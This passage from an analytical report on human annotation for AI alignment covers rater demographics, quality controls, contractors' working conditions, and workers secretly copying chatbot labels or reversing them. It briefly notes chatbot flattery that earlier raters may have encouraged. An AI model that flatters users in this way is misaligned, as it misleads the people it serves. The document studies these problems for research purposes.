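These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, which can hide differences on individual dilemmas. If 80% of one group and 20% of another favor empathy in one dilemma, and the figures are reversed in the next, both groups average 50%. In addition, an AI model generated the dilemmas, with instructions to make the trait preferable in some, undesirable in others and debatable in the rest. Any group with ordinary common sense would therefore have a moderate average.

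Still, the contrast with other studies suggests that the subject affects how much people disagree. Few of these dilemmas seem likely to involve hostility towards a social group or a political dispute. In *D3CODE*, comments that mentioned groups such as Muslims or transgender people produced the most disagreement, with an average spread of 0.47. The average was 0.41 for comments chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed and 0.31 for comments with moral content. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, all three samples put privacy above performance, but people were divided over whether to put fairness above performance. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness first.

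The differences also tend to be concentrated in particular items. In the analysis of DICES, race had no clear effect on safety ratings when the researchers held other traits constant. But in one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so its gap is probably larger than most. With so few raters, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

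Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns by dividing the *D3CODE* annotators into two random halves and fitting a model to each, using a method that shrinks weak effects towards zero. How much a person valued protecting others from harm was the only trait that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. About 40% of the effects that remained were combinations of a trait and particular kinds of words. Women, for example, tended to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. But only about 50% of the effects appeared in both halves, even though the halves had similar demographics and rated the same comments.

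Attitudes may predict labels better than demographics do. Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets for misogyny, and found that workers' politics, personality, moral identity and sexist attitudes affected what they tagged as hate speech. Maurer and colleagues analysed another dataset and found that the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. This result is less impressive because both questions come close to asking for the rating again.

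### Broad categories and false identities

Broad demographic categories can hide differences that cancel out when groups are combined. In DICES, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem and East Asian women were less likely, so a single "Asian" category would average the two. Lerner and colleagues divided race into White and non-White, but in POPQUORN the estimates for Black and Hispanic annotators fall on opposite sides of the estimate for White annotators.

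Narrower categories contain fewer raters, which makes estimates for them less precise. Homan and colleagues report that the odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about three times as high for Indigenous raters without a college education as for White raters. But only ten raters were Indigenous, and the plausible range for the ratio is 0.79 to 15.7.

All of these studies used English. *D3CODE* recruited only people who reported reading and writing it well, and these people may not be typical of China or Egypt. Participants could answer that they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Davani and colleagues removed these answers, but any guesses by people who didn't understand a comment stayed in the data, which could create false differences between regions.

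The majority judgments for each region are also less reliable than the dataset's size suggests. Davani and colleagues list comments that a majority found offensive in four regions but not in the other four. Comments averaged about 32 annotators each, or four per region. If opinion were evenly divided in every region, eight regions with three annotators each would split four to four by chance about 27% of the time.

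Ratings may also differ between groups because the groups saw different items. Maurer and colleagues found an apparent effect of being Hindu on ratings in a hate speech dataset, then traced it to chance. More Hindu annotators had received comments full of slang and misspellings, which they tended to rate as not hateful.

Researchers mostly rely on what annotators report about themselves. Maurer and colleagues had to discard accounts with conflicting self-descriptions, possibly because several people shared an account. Workers also have a reason to claim an identity when a task is open only to people who have it.

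False claims of group membership distort results most in small groups. Suppose a pool contains 900 people from a large group and 50 from a small one, and 2% of the large group claim to belong to the small one. These 18 false members make up 26% of the recorded small group. If 70% of the small group's real members and 40% of the large group, including the false members, judge an act wrong, the small group's recorded share is 62%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 22. If the false members also answer carelessly, they can create a gap where none exists, as when bogus respondents in the Pew study claimed to be Hispanic and approved of everything.

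### When skew flips a majority

Three numbers determine whether a skewed pool reverses the public's verdict: how far the public's majority is from an even split, how over-represented a group is, and how far that group's answers are from everyone else's. With two groups,

recorded share = public share + (group's share of the pool − its share of the public) × gap.

The table applies this to measured gaps, assuming that a group is over-represented by 30 percentage points, as in the running example.

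| Groups compared | Gap | Shift in the recorded share | Largest public majority that could flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 38 and older (fairness of deleting comments) | 4 points | 1.2 points | 51.2% |
| Bachelor's degree and high school (the same task) | 6 points | 1.8 points | 51.8% |
| Under 35 and 45–54 (empathy in everyday dilemmas) | 6 points | 1.8 points | 51.8% |
| White and Black raters (the lynching conversation) | 34 points | 10.2 points | 60.2% |

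Crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the public, and on the fairness task both traits push answers in the same direction, so together they would shift the share by about 3 points. For most questions, that is a smaller effect than a fifth of workers always clicking the same button, which moved the share by 12 points in the earlier example.

The conflict between fairness and performance is more vulnerable to the choice of annotators. The census-matched sample was almost evenly split on it, and it is the only conflict on which crowdworkers clearly differed from that sample. If individual answers follow a bell curve, a difference of a fifth of their spread moves the share on each side by roughly 9 percentage points. A pool made up only of crowdworkers could therefore show a clear majority on a question that divides the public almost evenly.

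In the lynching conversation, 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, including 66% of the raters who weren't White. At those rates, most raters would no longer call it unsafe if White raters made up more than about 53% of the pool. In the subset of *Social Chemistry 101* whose annotators gave demographic details, 83 of 100 workers were White. In a pool with that make-up, 41% would call the reply unsafe.

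White people are a majority of the US public, so even a representative sample might not produce a majority for "unsafe". The raters reached one because the researchers had balanced that group by race. Matching annotators to the census corrects a skewed pool if the developer wants the public's judgment, but a developer who wants to know whether a remark threatens the people it refers to has to recruit enough of those people and report their answers separately.

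## Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers

A developer that hires its own annotators can't always balance them by race or gender. When OpenAI recruited contractors to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, it couldn't legally choose them by demographic group. It instead asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

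That question was one part of a screening test. Candidates also flagged sensitive passages, ranked several model answers to the same prompt and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

Researchers who recruit on open platforms usually screen workers for attention or a good record, whereas OpenAI also screened for people who shared its researchers' judgment. This screening suits the role Coyne describes in which annotators extend the developer's own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned with the preferences of their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it is aligned with human values more broadly.

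### Two small teams in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. OpenAI had already moved away from open platforms such as Mechanical Turk by 2020, when it hired and trained its own annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

Bai and colleagues started by recruiting on Mechanical Turk but also ended up with a regular team of about 30 people, roughly half of them from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk half usually produced 80–85% of the team's comparisons. They took on more work, and they had a reason to hurry because they were paid per task instead of per hour. A larger group of Mechanical Turk workers mainly tried to provoke harmful answers.

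| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic's regular team | Anthropic's other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered the survey | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |

The two regular teams had different ethnic skews. Of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality, four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American. OpenAI's annotators for the 2020 project were more likely to be White and American, so the make-up of one company's pool can change a great deal within two years. Both teams skewed young, with only one of 47 respondents aged 55 or over. Fewer than half of the InstructGPT contractors answered the survey, so the figures for that team are rough.

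The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 63% between Anthropic's researchers and workers. OpenAI's screening test doesn't seem to explain the higher agreement, because Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and that group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

Reward models trained on the preferences of four-fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, only slightly below the 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. This eases the worry that the models learned individual quirks, but all the contractors worked on the same project under the same instructions.

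Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations and found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because choosing between two responses was harder. Dropping people with low scores would have pushed the team towards easy conversations. The researchers also discussed hard cases with the whole team on Slack, which probably made the labels more consistent, but it also made them less independent.

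Raters who aren't crowdworkers can also agree only modestly. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students in computer science relabel 720 of Anthropic's comparisons. Two students judged each comparison, choosing either response or neither. They made the same choice 59% of the time (kappa = 0.40).

### What the InstructGPT labels measured

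About 1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgment, and about 7% contained sensitive content. The contractors' moral views therefore influenced the model mostly through how they ranked answers to other requests.

Those rankings are hard to interpret as moral judgments, because OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data. A contractor who ranked a useful but harmful answer first might have been following the instructions despite disapproving of the answer. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues initially asked whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

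A careless ranking also did more damage than a careless click. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers turned each ranking into every possible pair:

number of comparisons = *K*(*K* − 1) / 2,

where *K* is the number of answers. One ranking of nine answers produces 36 comparisons, all from the same person in the same state of mind.

### The workforce in 2026

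OpenAI stopped publishing details about its annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found none for GPT-4 and follow-up work. Much of what is known about the current workforce comes from two September 2026 reports by 404 Media, a technology news site.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. According to one guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also check that ChatGPT doesn't flatter users or present itself as human. Some annotators prefer answers that endorse the user's view, so earlier raters may have helped cause the flattery that OpenAI now relies on human raters to correct.

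This account comes from leaked documents and one anonymous worker, but the companies' replies support parts of it. OpenAI told Cox that it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

For the second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. According to an internal document, such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, at least 250 times as many as worked on InstructGPT. Some contractors review others' work and look for signs of AI use. Under their guide, these reviewers must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI themselves or rely on AI detectors, which the guide describes as unreliable.

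Two of the three said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three had worked for Mercor. The company said on the record that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

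These accounts show that AI use is a recognised problem, but not how common it is. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. Dismissals can include people whom reviewers wrongly suspected, and they exclude everyone the reviewers missed. Dismissing a contractor also leaves their earlier labels in the data unless the developer discards them.

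### Choosing at random, or choosing the worst

A fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Cox doesn't say whether any of this work was for OpenAI.

Whether that is right depends on the size of the pool. If a fraction *s* of the labels are deliberately reversed, and a share *p* of honest annotators prefer the better response, then

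recorded share = (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*).

If 90% of 10,000 contractors prefer the better response and all label equally often, one who reverses every label lowers the recorded share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In Bai and colleagues' early data, about 20 people supplied 80% of the labels, an average of 4% each. With the same 90% preference, one such person reversing every label would lower the recorded share to 86.8% and the reward gap between the two responses from 2.20 to 1.88.

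By this formula, one person who always picks the worse response does as much damage as two who choose at random. Such annotators would have to outnumber honest ones to reverse the majority in a large sample, but just one can reverse the result for an item with a single label.

### Pay, time limits and unclear scoring

The fourth contractor acted partly on purpose, but working conditions can also make willing people careless. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer, so it makes sense to finish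 tasks quickly when they appear.

More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work. Workers who don't know how reviewers score their ratings have a reason to guess what the reviewers want, and if many make the same guess, the error becomes systematic.

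The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) produced the report with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and the Communications Workers of America. The union campaigns for better conditions, so it has an interest in these findings. The respondents also included people who rate search results. The survey asked whether respondents had enough time but didn't measure their errors, so it is better evidence that they work under time pressure than of how much that pressure distorts their labels.

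One worker's experience suggests how this pressure arises. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, a pseudonymous woman recalls that her first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined, and that a manager later announced it was cancelled. Her next job was rating conversations between chatbots and users, including whether the tone was appropriate. Training began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid this project would also stop, so she worked until she had to sleep.

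Contractors who worked on InstructGPT seem to have had better conditions. All 19 who answered OpenAI's anonymous survey found the instructions clear, and 17 thought the pay was fair. They could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, though this would be harder to arrange for ten thousand people.

### How often workers use AI

The best early estimates of how often crowd workers use AI come from writing tasks. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written for an earlier study from summaries written by ChatGPT. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, or 15 at a stricter threshold. The published estimate is therefore 33–46%, but with so few summaries, the true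 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

The next month, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave a similar task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used AI. In a second experiment with 720 people, asking them not to use AI and making it harder to copy the text cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Of 31 workers whom the researchers identified with high confidence as AI users, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

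In a more recent study, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran several surveys with 250 participants in total. The share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their countermeasures reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. Mechanical Turk has since closed, and workers who used AI there may now do so on other platforms.

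Prolific samples sometimes show more signs of possible AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Trying to copy or paste doesn't prove that a participant used AI. In the 2023 Prolific study, the classifier labelled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker had not.

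None of these studies measured AI use in moral judgments or among the laboratories' own contractors. Someone who only has to click on the better of two responses saves little effort by consulting a chatbot. But Project Lily's contractors also write summaries and critiques, tasks closer to those in the studies. A contractor who gets a critique from a chatbot may well take the rating from it too.

### Why AI-assisted answers look like good work

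*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that language models can reliably follow complex instructions, so passing an attention check is little evidence that a person produced the answer.

AI-assisted answers can look better than ones people write themselves. In the 2023 Prolific study, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the key terms in the original, compared with 31% for the others. They were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27%. This may suit a developer who only needs an accurate summary, but one who pays for a moral judgment wants to know what a person thinks, and a chatbot's verdict doesn't show that, however well argued it is.

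An example shows how the similarity misleads. Suppose annotators judge 100 acts as "wrong" or "acceptable", and on each act 70% of people would give one verdict and 30% the other. A third of the annotators copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, which agrees with the public's majority on 80 acts and disagrees on 20. Half of all verdicts are "wrong" and half are "acceptable", so chance agreement is 50%.

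| What a third of the annotators do | Agreement between two annotators | Kappa | Acts on which a large pool reverses the public's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for themselves, like everyone else | 58% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Click at random | 54% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 64% | 0.29 | 20 |

Copying, unlike random clicking, nearly doubles kappa (the measure of agreement between raters) and reverses the verdict on 20 of the 100 acts. On those 20, the share of recorded ratings that favor the public's verdict falls from 70% to 47%, and the reward model's gap between that verdict and the opposite one falls from 0.85 to −0.13. On the other 80, the gap grows to 1.39, so the reward model overstates how much people agree.

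Scoring annotators by their agreement with colleagues would make this worse. In the example, people who copy the chatbot match other annotators' labels 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people who answer for themselves, so dropping the lowest scorers would remove honest annotators first. Real copying would be less uniform, because people use different chatbots and phrase their questions differently. Still, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than the human annotators in their study did.

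*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. For the study, 468 Prolific workers scored 900 responses, with about five workers per response. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average score better (alpha 0.58) than a typical worker agreed with the average of the others (0.32). The comparison slightly favors o3, because the average it was compared with included one more person. Some workers may also have used AI, which would have raised o3's agreement score. But if o3 had done the job under a worker's name, a check based on agreement would have ranked it above most of the workers.

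When the researchers inspected the disagreements, they tended to side with o3, and they suspected that workers had lacked time or knowledge. A model may give the more useful label on such tasks. Moral judgments are different when the aim is to learn what people think, because models have their own leanings. In the self-driving car dilemmas, for instance, GPT-4 favored people over pets much more strongly than the Moral Machine's volunteers did. If workers copied its answers, a developer would record that stronger preference as a human one.

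A developer who trains on AI feedback chooses the model and writes its instructions. When a contractor secretly consults a chatbot, the developer doesn't know which model was used or what it was told, and may then use the resulting labels to test whether an AI judge agrees with people. Suppose the judge matches 76% of the labels that people produce themselves. If a third of the labels came from the same model as the judge and always matched the judge's verdict, the measured agreement would rise to 84% even though the judge had not improved.

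## Which quality controls carry over to annotation for alignment

The value of most quality controls, including checks for labels that contractors copied from a chatbot, depends on what the labels are for. A copied label is a serious fault if the developer wanted to know what people think, but it might be acceptable if the developer only wanted someone to apply its written policy and the label does so correctly.

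Coyne calls the three possible roles of annotators *extension* (of the developer's judgment), *evidence* (about a fact or a community's views) and *authority*. Annotators with authority act like a small legislature, and the developer has reason to follow their decision even while disagreeing with it.

The right quality checks depend on the annotators' role. Scoring annotators against the developer's own answers makes sense only under extension. Agreement between annotators is a good sign under extension and on questions of fact, because each question has a single answer. When annotators report opinions or hold authority, there is no reason to expect agreement, and removing dissenters discards judgments the annotation was meant to collect. A developer studying opinion should also keep the percentage on each side, not only the majority verdict.

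Coyne finds that real projects mix the roles. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors for agreement with its researchers, but its question about sensitive speech suggests it also wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. Anthropic wanted workers' own reading of "harmful", but its Slack discussions diluted that reading. Coyne recommends separate annotation projects for separate questions. A company can decide for itself how excited its chatbot should sound, but it should consult community standards about offensive words and a representative group about whether the chatbot should take sides in politics.

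### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

The wording of a task can determine whether annotators apply a written rule or give their own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first kind of task *prescriptive* and the second *descriptive*. To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

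| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (detailed guidelines) | 94% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (short definition only) | 73% | 0.15 |

People who received only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views. Many alignment projects give annotators little more than that, so the labels may mix annotators' opinions with their guesses about company policy.

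Detailed guidelines made annotators consistent, but annotators can consistently apply a bad rule. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a project that classified television programmes by violence. The researchers focused so closely on agreement that the clip show *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

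The table gives a verdict on ten common controls for each kind of task.

| Control | Fault it targets | What it assumes | Applying a rule | Giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Not reading | Careless people miss obvious questions | Transfers | Transfers |
| Approval ratings | Poor past work | Clients reject bad work | Does not transfer | Does not transfer |
| Limits on repeat participation | Prior exposure | Newcomers can replace experienced people | Does not transfer | Transfers with changes |
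| Gold questions | Mistakes and carelessness | The organiser knows the right answer | Transfers | Transfers with changes |
| Repeated items | Unstable answers | People don't remember their first answer | Transfers | Transfers |
| Agreement filters | Careless labels, unclear items | Disagreement is error | Transfers with changes | Does not transfer |
| Reliability weighting | Error-prone annotators | Each item has one true answer | Transfers | Does not transfer |
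| Demographic quotas and reweighting | Demographic skew | Participants resemble the rest of their group | Transfers with changes | Transfers with changes |
| Written reasons | Misread or unconsidered answers | People can and will explain themselves | Transfers with changes | Transfers with changes |
| AI-use detection | Answers from chatbots | Copied answers look different | Transfers with changes | Transfers with changes |

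Attention checks carry over because a moral judgment from someone who hasn't read the question is worthless for both research and alignment. There should be only a few, placed early, since two checks improved Stagnaro and colleagues' samples without making them less representative. Approval ratings don't work as a quality control for either purpose because clients hardly ever reject work.

Psychologists can exclude people who have taken part before, but annotators are hired to judge many similar items. Experience helps them apply a rule, but when the task is to give an opinion, a developer can limit how many similar items each person judges and shuffle the order. Eckman and colleagues recommend shuffling because an answer can move towards the previous item or away from it, and because tired people answer less carefully. But shuffling would not have cancelled the order effect in the trolley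 experiments, so a limit is still useful.

When annotators apply a rule, disagreement can reveal a gap in the guidelines, so the developer should investigate disputed items before discarding any. If annotators are giving their own opinions, keeping only the items they agree on removes the contested questions, as happened in the ETHICS dataset.

### Gold questions reward agreement with the organiser

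Organisers mix ordinary tasks with gold questions, whose answers they have fixed in advance, so that annotators can't tell which answers count towards their score. They retrain or drop annotators who get too many gold questions wrong. Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a set of gold questions before starting.

Screening with gold questions works well when the moral questions are obvious. Suppose the gold answer is "acceptable" for five acts and "wrong" for five others, and the pass mark is nine out of ten. An attentive person who gets each question right 97% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, while someone who clicks at random has a 1% chance. A person who always clicks "acceptable" gets five right and fails. With only five questions and a pass mark of four, 19% of random clickers would pass.

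Contested gold questions select for agreement with the organiser. Suppose six of the ten questions are obvious and four are contested, and the pass mark is eight. Everyone answers the obvious questions correctly, so passing requires matching the organiser on at least two of the contested ones. The pool consists of two equal groups, whose members agree with the organiser on each contested question 90% and 30% of the time. Almost everyone in the first group passes, but only 35% of the second group does.

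The more agreeable group now makes up 74% of the pool. On a new question that divides the groups the same way, support for the organiser's answer rises from 60% to 74%, and the reward gap grows from 0.41 to 1.07. Every annotator, including those the organiser dropped, was honest and attentive.

Under extension, the test should do this, and the developer should describe the labels as its own policy. To study opinion, a developer should use only gold questions on which nearly everyone agrees. It should check for this agreement in a pilot with each group it wants to represent, because an answer that seems obvious to most of the pool may be contested within one of these groups.

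### The Dawid–Skene algorithm, step by step

Reliability weighting gives more influence to annotators who appear more accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with errors in patient records, where several observers may disagree and nobody knows the patient's true condition. The algorithm estimates the true answers and each observer's accuracy together:

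1. Take the majority answer to each item as a first estimate of the truth.
2. Score each annotator by how often their answers match the current estimates.
3. Estimate the answer to each item again, giving more weight to annotators with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The estimates are probabilities. If the algorithm assigns a 60% probability to "wrong", it credits each annotator who chose "wrong" with 0.6 of a correct answer.

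In the simplest version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, each annotator has a single accuracy, *a*. Taking logarithms turns the fitted model into a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains. If the two answers are equally common, the weight of a person's vote is

weight = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)).

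Suppose an annotator judges ten acts, three of which involve killing animals for food. The annotator believes this is wrong and says so, while nearly everyone else accepts it. On the other seven acts, the annotator agrees with the majority. The algorithm scores the annotator at 0.7, which gives a weight of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Someone who matches the estimated answers 95% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, which is more than the combined weight of three such dissenters.

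The lower weight applies to every subject, even those the dissenter may judge very well, such as fraud or cruelty to children. Weighting can also overturn a majority. If two annotators with an accuracy of 0.7 call an act wrong and one with an accuracy of 0.95 calls it acceptable, the algorithm assigns a 78% probability to "acceptable". In the next round, it lowers the scores of the two who said "wrong".

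The full version records, for each true answer, how often each annotator gives each possible answer. In the example, the dissenter might have condemned all five acts that the majority condemned and three of the five that it accepted. The algorithm would record 100% accuracy on wrong acts and 40% on acceptable ones, which again averages 0.7. It would give less weight to the person's "wrong" votes on every subject, and treat a single "acceptable" vote as conclusive because the person had never given that answer about an act the majority condemned. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, call probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 implausible, and avoid them by starting with a mild assumption about how accurate people are.

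Pullin and colleagues apply the model to anaesthetists assessing patients and dentists assessing teeth. A tooth's condition doesn't depend on the dentists' opinions, so a dentist who keeps disagreeing with colleagues is probably making mistakes. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". On a contested moral question, it may measure only popularity. An annotator who disagrees with the majority more than half of the time gets a negative weight, so their judgment that an act is wrong counts as evidence that it is acceptable.

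Gold questions let an organiser count each person's errors directly, as *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) does when the true answers are known. But a high score on obvious questions shows that someone was paying attention, which is a poor reason to give their answers more weight on contested questions.

Chew and colleagues propose a test of whether a task has one shared answer. Annotators judge whether each other's labels are valid, and a statistical model separates the effects of hard items from those of particular annotators and pairs of annotators. If hard items explain most of the rejected labels, it is reasonable to assume a single shared answer. If certain pairs keep accepting each other's labels and rejecting everyone else's, the annotators probably hold different views.

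### Building reliability into preference training

Two methods from 2026 account for annotator reliability in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) first applies Dawid–Skene with three possible answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), drops the ties and gives the remaining comparisons more weight when reliable annotators agree.

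Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that annotators have a true preference but that something, such as distraction, sometimes reverses the label. Their flipping-aware DPO estimates the probability of a reversal, ε, for each comparison from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the model, and how clearly the model favours one of them. It then trains the model with the earlier formula for contractors who deliberately reverse their labels, using ε in place of *s*. If ε exceeds one half, training can push the model towards the response the annotator rejected.

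| Method and test | Labels | Standard DPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO, Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Human | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO, Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard win rate | Human | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Flipping-aware, Pythia 1B, accuracy | No added flips | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| Flipping-aware, Pythia 1B, win rate | No added flips | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| Flipping-aware, Pythia 1B, accuracy | 40% simulated flips | 51.9% | 70.8% |
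| Flipping-aware, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 40% simulated flips | 65.0% | 78.9% |

The RGPO figures come from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, so the disagreement is real. Huang and colleagues used only its helpfulness ratings, and AI judges scored the resulting models. The results therefore show that RGPO improves scores on chatbot benchmarks, but not how many human mistakes it corrected. Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from the Dawid–Skene step. Without it, the win rate was 35.8%, barely better than standard DPO.

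Huang and colleagues also found that the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labelled very few items, so there was little evidence for scoring them. A developer who dropped low-scoring annotators would have lost many just because they had labelled so little. In the second dataset, HelpSteer2, the researchers didn't know who had given each label, so they treated the first label listed for every item as coming from one annotator, the second as coming from another, and so on. RGPO still helped in most tests, so some of its benefit may come from discounting disputed comparisons rather than from finding unreliable people.

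For moral questions, discarding disputed comparisons or giving them less weight can be harmful. RGPO discards ties, and it raised their share from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. It also weights the remaining comparisons by agreement. With the simplest scaling and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 60–40 split gets 0.51. Yet the model trains only on the majority's choice, so even the 60–40 comparison pushes it towards an ever-larger gap between the two responses. Training on every vote separately would push it towards a gap of 0.41, which matches the split.

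The flipping-aware results in the table come from UltraFeedback, whose original preferences came from an AI model. Xu and colleagues flipped some of these by computer, using a rule based on features such as length, which is the kind of pattern the method looks for. Human errors may be less regular. Without added flips, the method raised accuracy by almost five points but didn't improve the win rate, so its large gains with 40% of labels flipped are weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary human labels.

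*RE-PO* (2025) goes further than RGPO by comparing annotators with the model itself, giving less weight to MultiPref annotators whose labels conflict with the preferences the model is learning. If the model has already learned the majority's moral view, this could gradually remove other views from the training signal.

### Comparing people with themselves

Repeating items doesn't require assuming a shared truth, because it compares a person's answers only with that person's other answers. A vegetarian who condemns killing animals for food in both sessions counts as consistent. Repetition can't detect a stable misunderstanding of the question, and people may remember their first answer if the second session comes too soon.

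A developer can also show people their earlier answers and ask whether they still accept them. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the annotators reviewed the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. When the researchers defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the sentences accounted for more of the variation than the annotators did. When they defined it as an answer that the annotator who gave it later rejected, almost all of the measured variation was between annotators. The definition of error therefore affects whether the annotators or the sentences seem to be the main source of unreliability, even in a task with much less moral content than judging harm.

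Other researchers estimate consistency without repeating any items. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) warn that filters based on agreement can silence minorities. If most annotators of a text about a war come from one side, people from the other side will look like bad annotators. The researchers instead give an AI model ten of a person's labels, have it predict the rest, and drop people whose labels it predicts badly.

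Dutta and colleagues tested this on two collections of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness. They kept about 70% of annotators in one and 55% in the other, and the model predicted each political group's majority labels better after this filter than after one based on agreement. But removing people whose labels are hard to predict tends to make a group's labels easier to predict, whether or not those people were careless. A person with settled but unusual views may also be hard to predict from ten examples. The filter generally kept Democrats at the highest rate, so it may alter the political balance of the pool.

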